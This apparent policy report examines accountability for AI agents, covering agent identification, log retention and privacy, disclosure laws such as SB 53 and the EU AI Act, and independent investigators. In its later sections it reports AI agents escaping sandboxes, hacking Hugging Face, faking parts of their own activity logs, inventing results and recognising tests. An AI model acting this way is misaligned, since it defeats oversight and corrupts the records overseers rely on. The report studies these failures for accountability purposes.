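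For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Their conclusion that most agents don't disclose this goes a little further than the evidence. Like the index's safety entries, these entries cover only what developers had published by the end of 2025. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but that wouldn't help Maria much, since she never dealt with Paulo's agent.

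A website may find little evidence even if it looks carefully. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Comet runs on the user's computer. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, receives instructions and carries them out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact the website directly. If Paulo used Comet, the hotel would see a request from Paulo's computer, while the screenshots and instructions would have gone through Perplexity, a company Maria has no reason to suspect.

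### Whose agent was it?

A website can use several kinds of evidence to identify an agent:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Which program the sender claims to be | Anyone can copy it |
| Internet address | Which network the request came from | An agent on a home computer has the same address as its user |
| Signed request | Which company's key signed the request | It needn't identify the user |
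| Identifier for one agent or run | Which account or task the request belongs to | Websites may use it to track the user |

A signature is the hardest of these to fake. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that signed its requests. The method is the same as for signed log entries. OpenAI signs each request with its secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who copies ChatGPT Agent's user-agent string but doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

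A valid signature would prove to the hotel that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it might not prove what the request contained. The standard that OpenAI uses, HTTP Message Signatures, lets the signer choose which parts of a request to cover. If the signature covers the hotel's web address and the time but not the form, it can't show which surname the agent typed. The signature also wouldn't prove that Paulo asked for a cancellation or had any right to cancel Maria's room. Maria can't use the signature if the hotel's server discarded it after checking it.

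The signature also points only to OpenAI. To identify Paulo, somebody has to match the request to an account. A permanent identifier for Paulo's agent would make this easier, but it would also create the tracking risk that Flanagan warned about.

A new identifier for each run would avoid most of that. The hotel could give it to Maria, and she could quote it to the provider. Only the provider could connect it to Paulo, so she would depend on the provider to answer her.

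### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their agents hard to recognise, because websites can block agents they recognise. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the browser maker's AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store, and it repeated this after the launch. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) complained on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and accused Comet of posing as Google Chrome. Amazon sued a few days later.

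Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

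Judge Smith wrote that Perplexity's choice not to use a user-agent string announcing the agent was "at the core of the dispute". But the court ruled on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which is what the hacking law is about, and left open whether an agent has to identify itself. It concluded that, on the evidence so far, the user had accessed them with the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary customers who let an agent shop for them.

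The court stressed that its ruling was narrow. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for its agent's actions, including under tort law, which covers compensation for harm. It also left Amazon free to regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning does not bind a court in Lisbon, but if a court there applied it to the cancellation, it would treat Paulo as the person who used the hotel's website. Maria would at least have someone to complain to, but Paulo may know less about what happened than anyone else involved. He typed one sentence and received a report that it was done, while his provider has the details.

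Since losing the appeal, Amazon has relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

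Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has business reasons to object. It sells its own AI agents and complains that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

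Amazon evidently managed to recognise Muse anyway. It has staff who build tools for this, and the district court found that their work on Comet had cost significantly more than $5,000. A small hotel probably has nobody to do that work, and it has less reason to want it done, because an agent that books a room brings it business. So Maria can't count on the hotel knowing that the request came from an agent.

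### Seeing the record

Suppose Maria has somehow traced the request to Paulo's provider. The transcript of the run would answer most of her questions, since it contains Paulo's instruction, what the agent typed and what the hotel's website returned. It may also contain Paulo's reason for cancelling, his other travel plans and part of his inbox. A more complete log would help Maria more, but it would also expose more about Paulo.

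Other people besides Paulo may have something to lose. If the agent belonged to a travel company, the log might record which employee approved each action and how long they took. A manager could use that log to monitor staff, even if the company started keeping it to protect customers. The transcript also includes the company's instructions to the agent, which the company may consider a trade secret.

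The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but it also gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, usually within a month. Maria could use this right to ask the hotel for the record of her cancelled booking. Giving her a copy must not harm other people's rights, so the hotel might remove anything that identifies Paulo. The law doesn't cover what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so it probably gives Maria no right to a copy of anything on Paulo's own computer.

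She could make the same request to the agent's provider, but the provider would first have to find her in its records. She has no account there, and its log may contain only "Costa, 12 March", which the provider would reasonably assume refers to Paulo.

By then the log may no longer exist. If the agent cancelled the room in January and the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the log will have been gone for weeks when Maria arrives in March. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no log. They usually ask for this to protect their own clients' data, but it also removes evidence an outsider might need.

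### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

US courts had to weigh the need for evidence against users' privacy on a much larger scale in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and some of the best evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles was in its users' conversations. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it, and the publishers feared they were losing evidence.

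On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI told users that the order didn't affect its Enterprise customers or software customers with no-retention contracts. One ChatGPT user asked to join the case to defend his privacy, but the judge refused. Until the duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, OpenAI kept logs that millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit had tried to delete.

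The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It said that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations.

In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations without copied articles could matter too, because OpenAI argued that its use of the articles was fair. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The publishers would also need the conversations without copied articles to estimate how often ChatGPT copies them, because 2,000 examples alone don't show how many conversations had no copying.

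The court relied on several safeguards. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had stored, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could use the data and for what. These are serious protections, but removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with an employer may still be easy to identify.

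Maria's request is much easier to reconcile with privacy, because she needs only a few lines from one run. But the publishers had lawyers and a lawsuit, and still spent months arguing over the sample. Maria lost a hotel room worth perhaps €200, which is too little to justify going to court for a log.

### Different views of the same record

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose giving each group of people its own view of an agent's record. Every view would carry the same action identifier, so that a later explanation can't drift away from the event it describes. For the cancelled room, the views might look like this:

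| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Paulo | The exact booking the agent cancelled, and whether he can still undo it |
| The provider's developers | The full sequence of steps and errors |
| An auditor | The permissions and policies in force, the versions of the model and harness, and any approvals |
| Maria | The cancellation of her room, the authority the agent claimed for it, the company responsible, and how to challenge it |

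This is the best available way to handle the conflict between evidence and privacy. Maria doesn't need to see Paulo's inbox to establish that his agent typed the wrong details, and she may not need his name if the provider takes responsibility for her complaint. Limiting access also makes it easier to justify keeping logs longer. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting the retention period by the type of action and preserving the relevant entries once a dispute begins. The provider could then keep the record of a cancellation for March until after March, and delete the record of a harmless search within days.

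The weakness is that the company holding the log usually decides what goes into Maria's view. Suppose she receives this: "The agent submitted a cancellation for Costa, 12 March, as instructed." Every word may be true, but the full log might show that the hotel's page had warned that two bookings matched and that the agent carried on regardless. Maria can't ask about the warning because she doesn't know it exists.

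OpenAI's offer to search its own logs had the same flaw. The company may have meant to search honestly, but it defined relevance more narrowly than the court did, and the publishers could challenge the offer only because they knew the size of the sample and had a judge to ask. In smaller disputes, someone independent would need access to the full record to check the extract against it. Tamper-evident logs would let that person confirm that nobody had changed the entries, but not that the provider had picked the right ones.

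### Getting the room back

Maria probably cares more about having somewhere to sleep than about the log. The hotel can reinstate her booking if the room is still free. If another guest has taken it, nobody can reverse the cancellation, and the question becomes who pays for a room elsewhere.

Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence that the people who build and study agents have planned for this. They collected 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each one, they recorded whether a reader could clearly see various functions of the system around the agent, including recovery and contestability. Recovery meant a way to undo, pause, repair or compensate for an effect in the outside world, so retrying the task didn't count. Contestability meant a way for someone to challenge an action and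 have it reviewed or put right.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Check before an action with consequences | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The rows for checks and recovery add up to 62 because the researchers judged each category irrelevant to one document. The only clear case of contestability came from work on AI design in general, so no document about a working agent clearly described how someone could challenge what the agent had done. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but they rarely described any procedure for those people.

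The gap between 37 and 1 depends a good deal on where the researchers drew the line between "clear" and "partial". If partial cases count too, the figures are 60 for records, 40 for recovery and 29 for contestability, so the gap is smaller but still large. One person did most of the coding, and the paper doesn't report whether a second person would have drawn the line in the same place.

The choice of documents matters even more. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents that described agents in enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't representative. A research paper on how well an agent books flights is unlikely to explain a refund procedure, while an airline that has one will describe it in its terms or on its complaints page. The researchers checked the 17 other documents separately and found the same pattern, though that is a small sample. They say the audit measures what the public can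 see and can't show how often companies have controls they don't disclose. The audit therefore doesn't show that only two in 63 agents can undo their mistakes.

The audit identifies a real problem for Maria even if the hidden procedures are good. A complaints process is useless to her if she can't find it, or if it begins by asking for her account number with the agent's provider. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined, but these controls are for the user. Maria had none, and she learned of the cancellation too late to stop it.

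Some attempts at repair could make matters worse. If Paulo notices that his own booking still stands and tells the agent to try again, it may cancel the room of a third guest called Costa. Version control lets a programmer restore a file that an agent has spoiled, but the effects can still spread, for example if someone has already released the faulty program. Shi and DiFranzo therefore argue that the harder an action is to repair, the stronger the check before it should be.

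For a cancellation, that check should show the user which booking is about to be cancelled, with the guest's full name, the room type and the price. Paulo might then have seen that the booking wasn't his. Asking only "Shall I go ahead and cancel?" would not have helped, because he did want to cancel a room.

The hotel could email the address on the booking and hold the room for a day before releasing it. Maria would then learn about the cancellation while the hotel could still undo it, and nobody would have to identify the agent or open its log.

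## What do disclosure laws require, and have they led to accountability?

The new AI laws require some companies to keep logs, tell people when they are dealing with an AI, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't require a hotel to warn Maria before releasing her room. Most of these duties cover only high-stakes uses or the largest developers, and some haven't taken effect yet.

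### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties by a year or more.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
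| Keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Developers and deployers, for the logs they control | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days (Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious (Article 50) | Developers of systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |

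The logs under Article 12 are mainly meant to help people spot risks and monitor the system. The Article lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. So a hiring agent's log could comply without a field for approvals, unless the technical standards add one.

Companies must keep logs for at least six months, but data-protection law gives them a reason not to keep them much longer. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have had no record of an incident like Anthropic's January break-in by the time it came to light in August.

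The logs are also meant for companies and regulators, and an authority can demand them. A rejected job applicant can't demand the logs but has a right under the Act to an explanation, written by the employer, of the AI's role in the decision.

An ordinary shopping or office agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require anyone to log its actions, keep the logs or report its mistakes. Article 50 may apply if the agent emails a hotel's staff, because a person reads the message. It probably doesn't apply if the agent fills in the hotel's cancellation form, as Paulo's did, because only software receives it.

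The same agent can become high-risk when someone gives it a different job. If a manager tells an AI office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer may take on the duties of a high-risk system's developer, including logging. The manager may not realise this, and the harness may not record what the law requires.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", whatever the model was doing. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. But a serious incident means something like a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a wrong booking wouldn't count.

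### California and New York

The two American laws cover developers of "frontier" models, which take more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

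Both laws have stricter rules for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. SB 53 also requires them to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and it bars all companies from making materially misleading claims about these risks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
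| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Public access to incident reports | None, apart from an anonymised yearly summary | Exempt from the public records law |

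The figures for New York come from Chip Dispatch and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A new state office can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the details may change.

Neither law would help our travellers. The travel company has no duties under either because it doesn't train frontier models. The developer of its model might have duties, but only for catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to log what an agent does.

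California's $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. It is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. Such a company may care less about the money than about the embarrassment of a lawsuit, which only the state's Attorney General can bring.

### When disclosure changes what companies do

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) argues that whether a disclosure law changes companies' behaviour depends on a cycle with two steps. First, people must get useful information while they are making a decision, and some of them must choose differently because of it. Companies must then notice those choices and respond by improving whatever the information describes. The law does little if either step fails.

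Agents cause problems at every stage of this cycle. A grade often covers something other than the agent the buyer gets, and even good information reaches only the buyer. Maria never chose Paulo's agent, and Paulo has little reason to switch because his agent reported that the job was done.

If travellers leave the travel company after overpaying a few times, the company may never learn why, and the model's developer may not hear about it at all. A developer that does respond may raise its score without improving the agent, for instance if its models learn to recognise tests.

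Ben-Shahar and Schneider are much more pessimistic about disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that most people don't read disclosures, and that those who do often can't understand or use them. A single disclosure may be too long to absorb, and even if every one were short, people would encounter far too many. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws because disclosure looks cheap and almost nobody opposes it.

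The 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 fits this argument well, but researchers read it too, and their complaints led Anthropic to change the product. Disclosures to regulators and experts can work even if no customer reads them, as long as the experts can act on what they find.

California and New York both adopted disclosure requirements but dropped proposals for outside audits. Mission Local reports that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, and later signed SB 53, which doesn't require them. New York's first draft also included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

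In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford object to the more basic assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to control it. They point out that a company can bury the important facts in a mass of material, and that visibility achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. They also argue that disclosing an algorithm's code isn't enough, because its behaviour depends on the people and organisations around it. Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins is an example of seeing without understanding, because its staff based it on the models' full reasoning and later revised it.

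*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) accepts that transparency isn't enough, but argues that critics often blame it when the fault lies with institutions that failed to act on a damning disclosure. The paper also distinguishes disclosure, in which outsiders get the original material, from communication, in which the company describes that material in its own words. Communication is easier to manipulate because outsiders can't check the description. The paper was about a draft of the AI Act, but the distinction applies to the other laws as well. Under SB 53, the developer writes all the required plans, summaries and short statements.

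### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has had an AI disclosure law long enough to test these arguments. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has covered employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

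$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men for interviews, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The law relies on applicants, journalists and other agencies to respond to the published ratio.

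People have had few numbers to react to. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

This looks like mass disobedience, but it may not be. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish that decision. The share of employers with a posted audit is

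$$\text{share posting} = \text{share covered} \times \text{share of those that comply},$$

and the investigators could observe only the left side, which was 4.6%. If 5% of the employers used a covered tool, about 92% of those complied. If half of them did, only about 9% complied. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing audit isn't evidence of either obedience or a violation.

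The published audits are hard to interpret too. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean either that the tools were fair or that employers with bad results didn't publish their audits. Those employers have an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, or to stop using them before they have to publish.

An enforcement agency could settle the question by asking employers what tools they use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department's true error rate is uncertain because these were only potential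 violations, but borderline judgements are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 to one.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little to look for violations itself. Waiting for complaints works badly here because applicants who get no notice usually don't know a tool was used. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

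An agent law could easily repeat this mistake. Many companies can plausibly argue that their agent only assists a person, especially if someone clicks "approve" at the end. Outsiders couldn't tell a company that made this argument privately from one that broke the law. New York State's registration rule for large frontier developers avoids part of the problem because it produces a list of companies that accept they are covered.

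### Did restaurant grades work?

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows are the usual example of successful disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a card with an A, B or C based on its latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

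This is the whole cycle that Fung, Graham and Weil describe. A diner sees the card at the door, understands it at a glance and can walk to the next restaurant. The owner notices the empty tables, knows the cause and can clean the kitchen.

The 20% figure, the most important part of the evidence, probably isn't an effect of the cards, though. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway.

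The remaining evidence is the rise in inspection scores, but inspectors award those scores, and some may have become more generous once a single point could decide whether a restaurant got an A. The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell about 5% a year faster there than in the rest of the state, though other changes in the city could explain some of this. The grades probably changed how restaurants behaved, but how many hospitalizations they prevented is much less certain.

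An app store could show a similar grade for agents beside the download button, where buyers would see it when choosing. It would be harder to match restaurant inspections. A health inspector works for the public, arrives unannounced and examines the actual kitchen, but agent testers usually don't examine the agent as the deployer has set it up. A kitchen's cleanliness also probably changes little from one day to the next, whereas a developer can replace an agent's model overnight.

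A diner who reads a restaurant's hygiene grade is the person who would get ill, whereas the buyer of an AI agent may be happy with a product that creates problems for strangers. A grade for agents would therefore probably put more pressure on developers to stop agents overpaying for their users' flights than to stop them cancelling other people's hotel rooms.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public test of California's law came about five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety plan. At that level, the plan called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it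 violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model did not have it. It admitted that the plan's wording was "ambiguous", and said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work.

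SB 53 helped make this dispute possible. OpenAI had published its plan before the law existed, but the law made breaking that promise a possible violation. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the plan.

But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A court could overrule the company on any of these points, but only if the Attorney General sued, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since. A law that holds developers to their own plans also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones, which are harder to violate.

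In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a similar view but shares ARI's concern about verification, and says California needs to strengthen its means of checking what companies disclose.

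The second test was the summer's break-ins. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The hack nevertheless seems like the kind of event that an AI safety law should cover.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the break-ins caused none. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

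The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

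This could matter because Mission Local reports that outside investigators later found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators' report came out in late August, after the official had spoken. It is debatable whether the faking showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the developer makes that judgement first. If it decides there is nothing to report, the state may never find out that the question came up.

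A lack of reports to the state would therefore be as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit. There may have been no critical incidents, or companies may have missed incidents or decided that they didn't count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he is also watching whether the industry complies with older laws, such as those on consumer protection and data security. A 2025 agreement that let OpenAI restructure in return for binding security commitments gives him further leverage.

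Attorneys general from 15 other states also relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. So far, general laws that predate AI agents have given officials more grounds to act than the law written for frontier AI.

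### What Congress asked Anthropic

On 10 August, 22 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic about its own break-ins. Their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) asked the company to publish the logs and answer 17 questions within two weeks. A similar letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

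The members asked some very good questions, including whether Anthropic could be sure it had found every incident. They also pointed out that its claim about what the models had believed seemed to rest on the models' own written reasoning, which Anthropic's earlier research had found unreliable. They asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter on 2 September. By his account, Anthropic hadn't released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. It hadn't said how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, or whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before the July review.

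Anthropic had written that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-ins. Casar's best argument for releasing the logs was that no outsider could check this claim without them. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic's misuse classifiers had reacted to the hacking exercise itself, so they might not have stopped a model that did something similar during innocent work. An outsider with the transcripts could have raised this point in August.

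The logs contained details of the attacks and presumably some of the victims' data, so it was reasonable not to publish them in full. That justifies removing passages or showing the logs to congressional staff in private, but not withholding everything. In Busuioc and colleagues' terms, the members received communication rather than the disclosure they had asked for.

Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic's longer investigation, published on 9 September, answered several of the questions, including those about undiscovered incidents and what the models had believed. It is unclear how much the letters influenced this. Anthropic had already described follow-up experiments in its August reply and was working with outside evaluators, so it might have published the same results anyway.

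The members couldn't have forced the company to do more. The powers of the bodies involved in these cases differ a good deal:

| Body | What it could compel | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's consumer department | Fines for missing audits and notices | Any minimum standard of fairness under Local Law 144 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports that meet the SB 53 definition | Reports of other incidents, or fines |
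| California's Attorney General | Records, through subpoenas, and fines if a court agrees | A fine under SB 53 for not reporting an incident that falls below the threshold |
| The 15 other attorneys general | Records, through formal demands under their own states' laws | Anything through the joint letter alone |
| The members of Congress who signed the letters | Nothing | The logs or the answers |

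A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party controls the committees, and the people who signed the letters were in the minority. They also wrote to the Republican Speaker of the House to ask for hearings.

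## What would turn records into accountability?

The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic asked good questions but couldn't make the company answer them. Some proposals would give outsiders the access or powers the members lacked. Others would limit the damage an agent can do, or make companies pay for it, even if nobody can reconstruct what went wrong.

### Outside investigators

Developers mostly investigate their own incidents and choose what to publish. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic asked to look into its break-ins, wants outsiders to check this work. Under METR's proposal of 14 October 2026, investigators would survey the developer's internal record of misbehaviour, then test whether that record understates the risk.

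The second step is necessary because a short list of incidents can mean either that the models rarely misbehave or that the company rarely notices. One possible test (an illustration, not METR's own method) comes from counting wild animals. Suppose the developer has found 40 incidents. Outsiders search the same transcripts in a different way and find 30, of which 20 are already on the developer's list. The developer therefore caught two-thirds of the outsiders' cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, the total is about

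$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

The two searches together found 50 cases, so about ten are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same kind of case, such as a harmful action that the model described as a simulation.

Outsiders can also test the monitoring by attacking it. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses.

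A full investigation needs much more access than a published report provides. After the Hugging Face hack in July, METR asked for access to the transcripts, staff and training data, and to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder. Each investigation would take weeks or months. At the time of the request, METR had recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by the large developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

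Anthropic agreed to most of this in September. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and employees may tell it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR doesn't appear to have published any results by 5 December, so we don't know whether outsiders would find a fifth incident or explain the known ones differently. But the agreement has already been useful, because Anthropic found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

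The public has not always learned more when outside reviewers had more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions, but readers have to take many of those conclusions on trust.

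METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A buyer or a legislator learns more from that disagreement than from another statement by the company.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that it is voluntary. A developer that dislikes an investigator's findings can refuse access next time, and an investigator who knows this may soften the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company, and announces that a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues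 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. No law required either company to give outsiders access, and none lets the public demand more.

There are also too few investigators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit. Yet Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They are unlikely to have time to investigate minor cases, such as an AI agent that overpays for flights.

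### What to keep for an investigation

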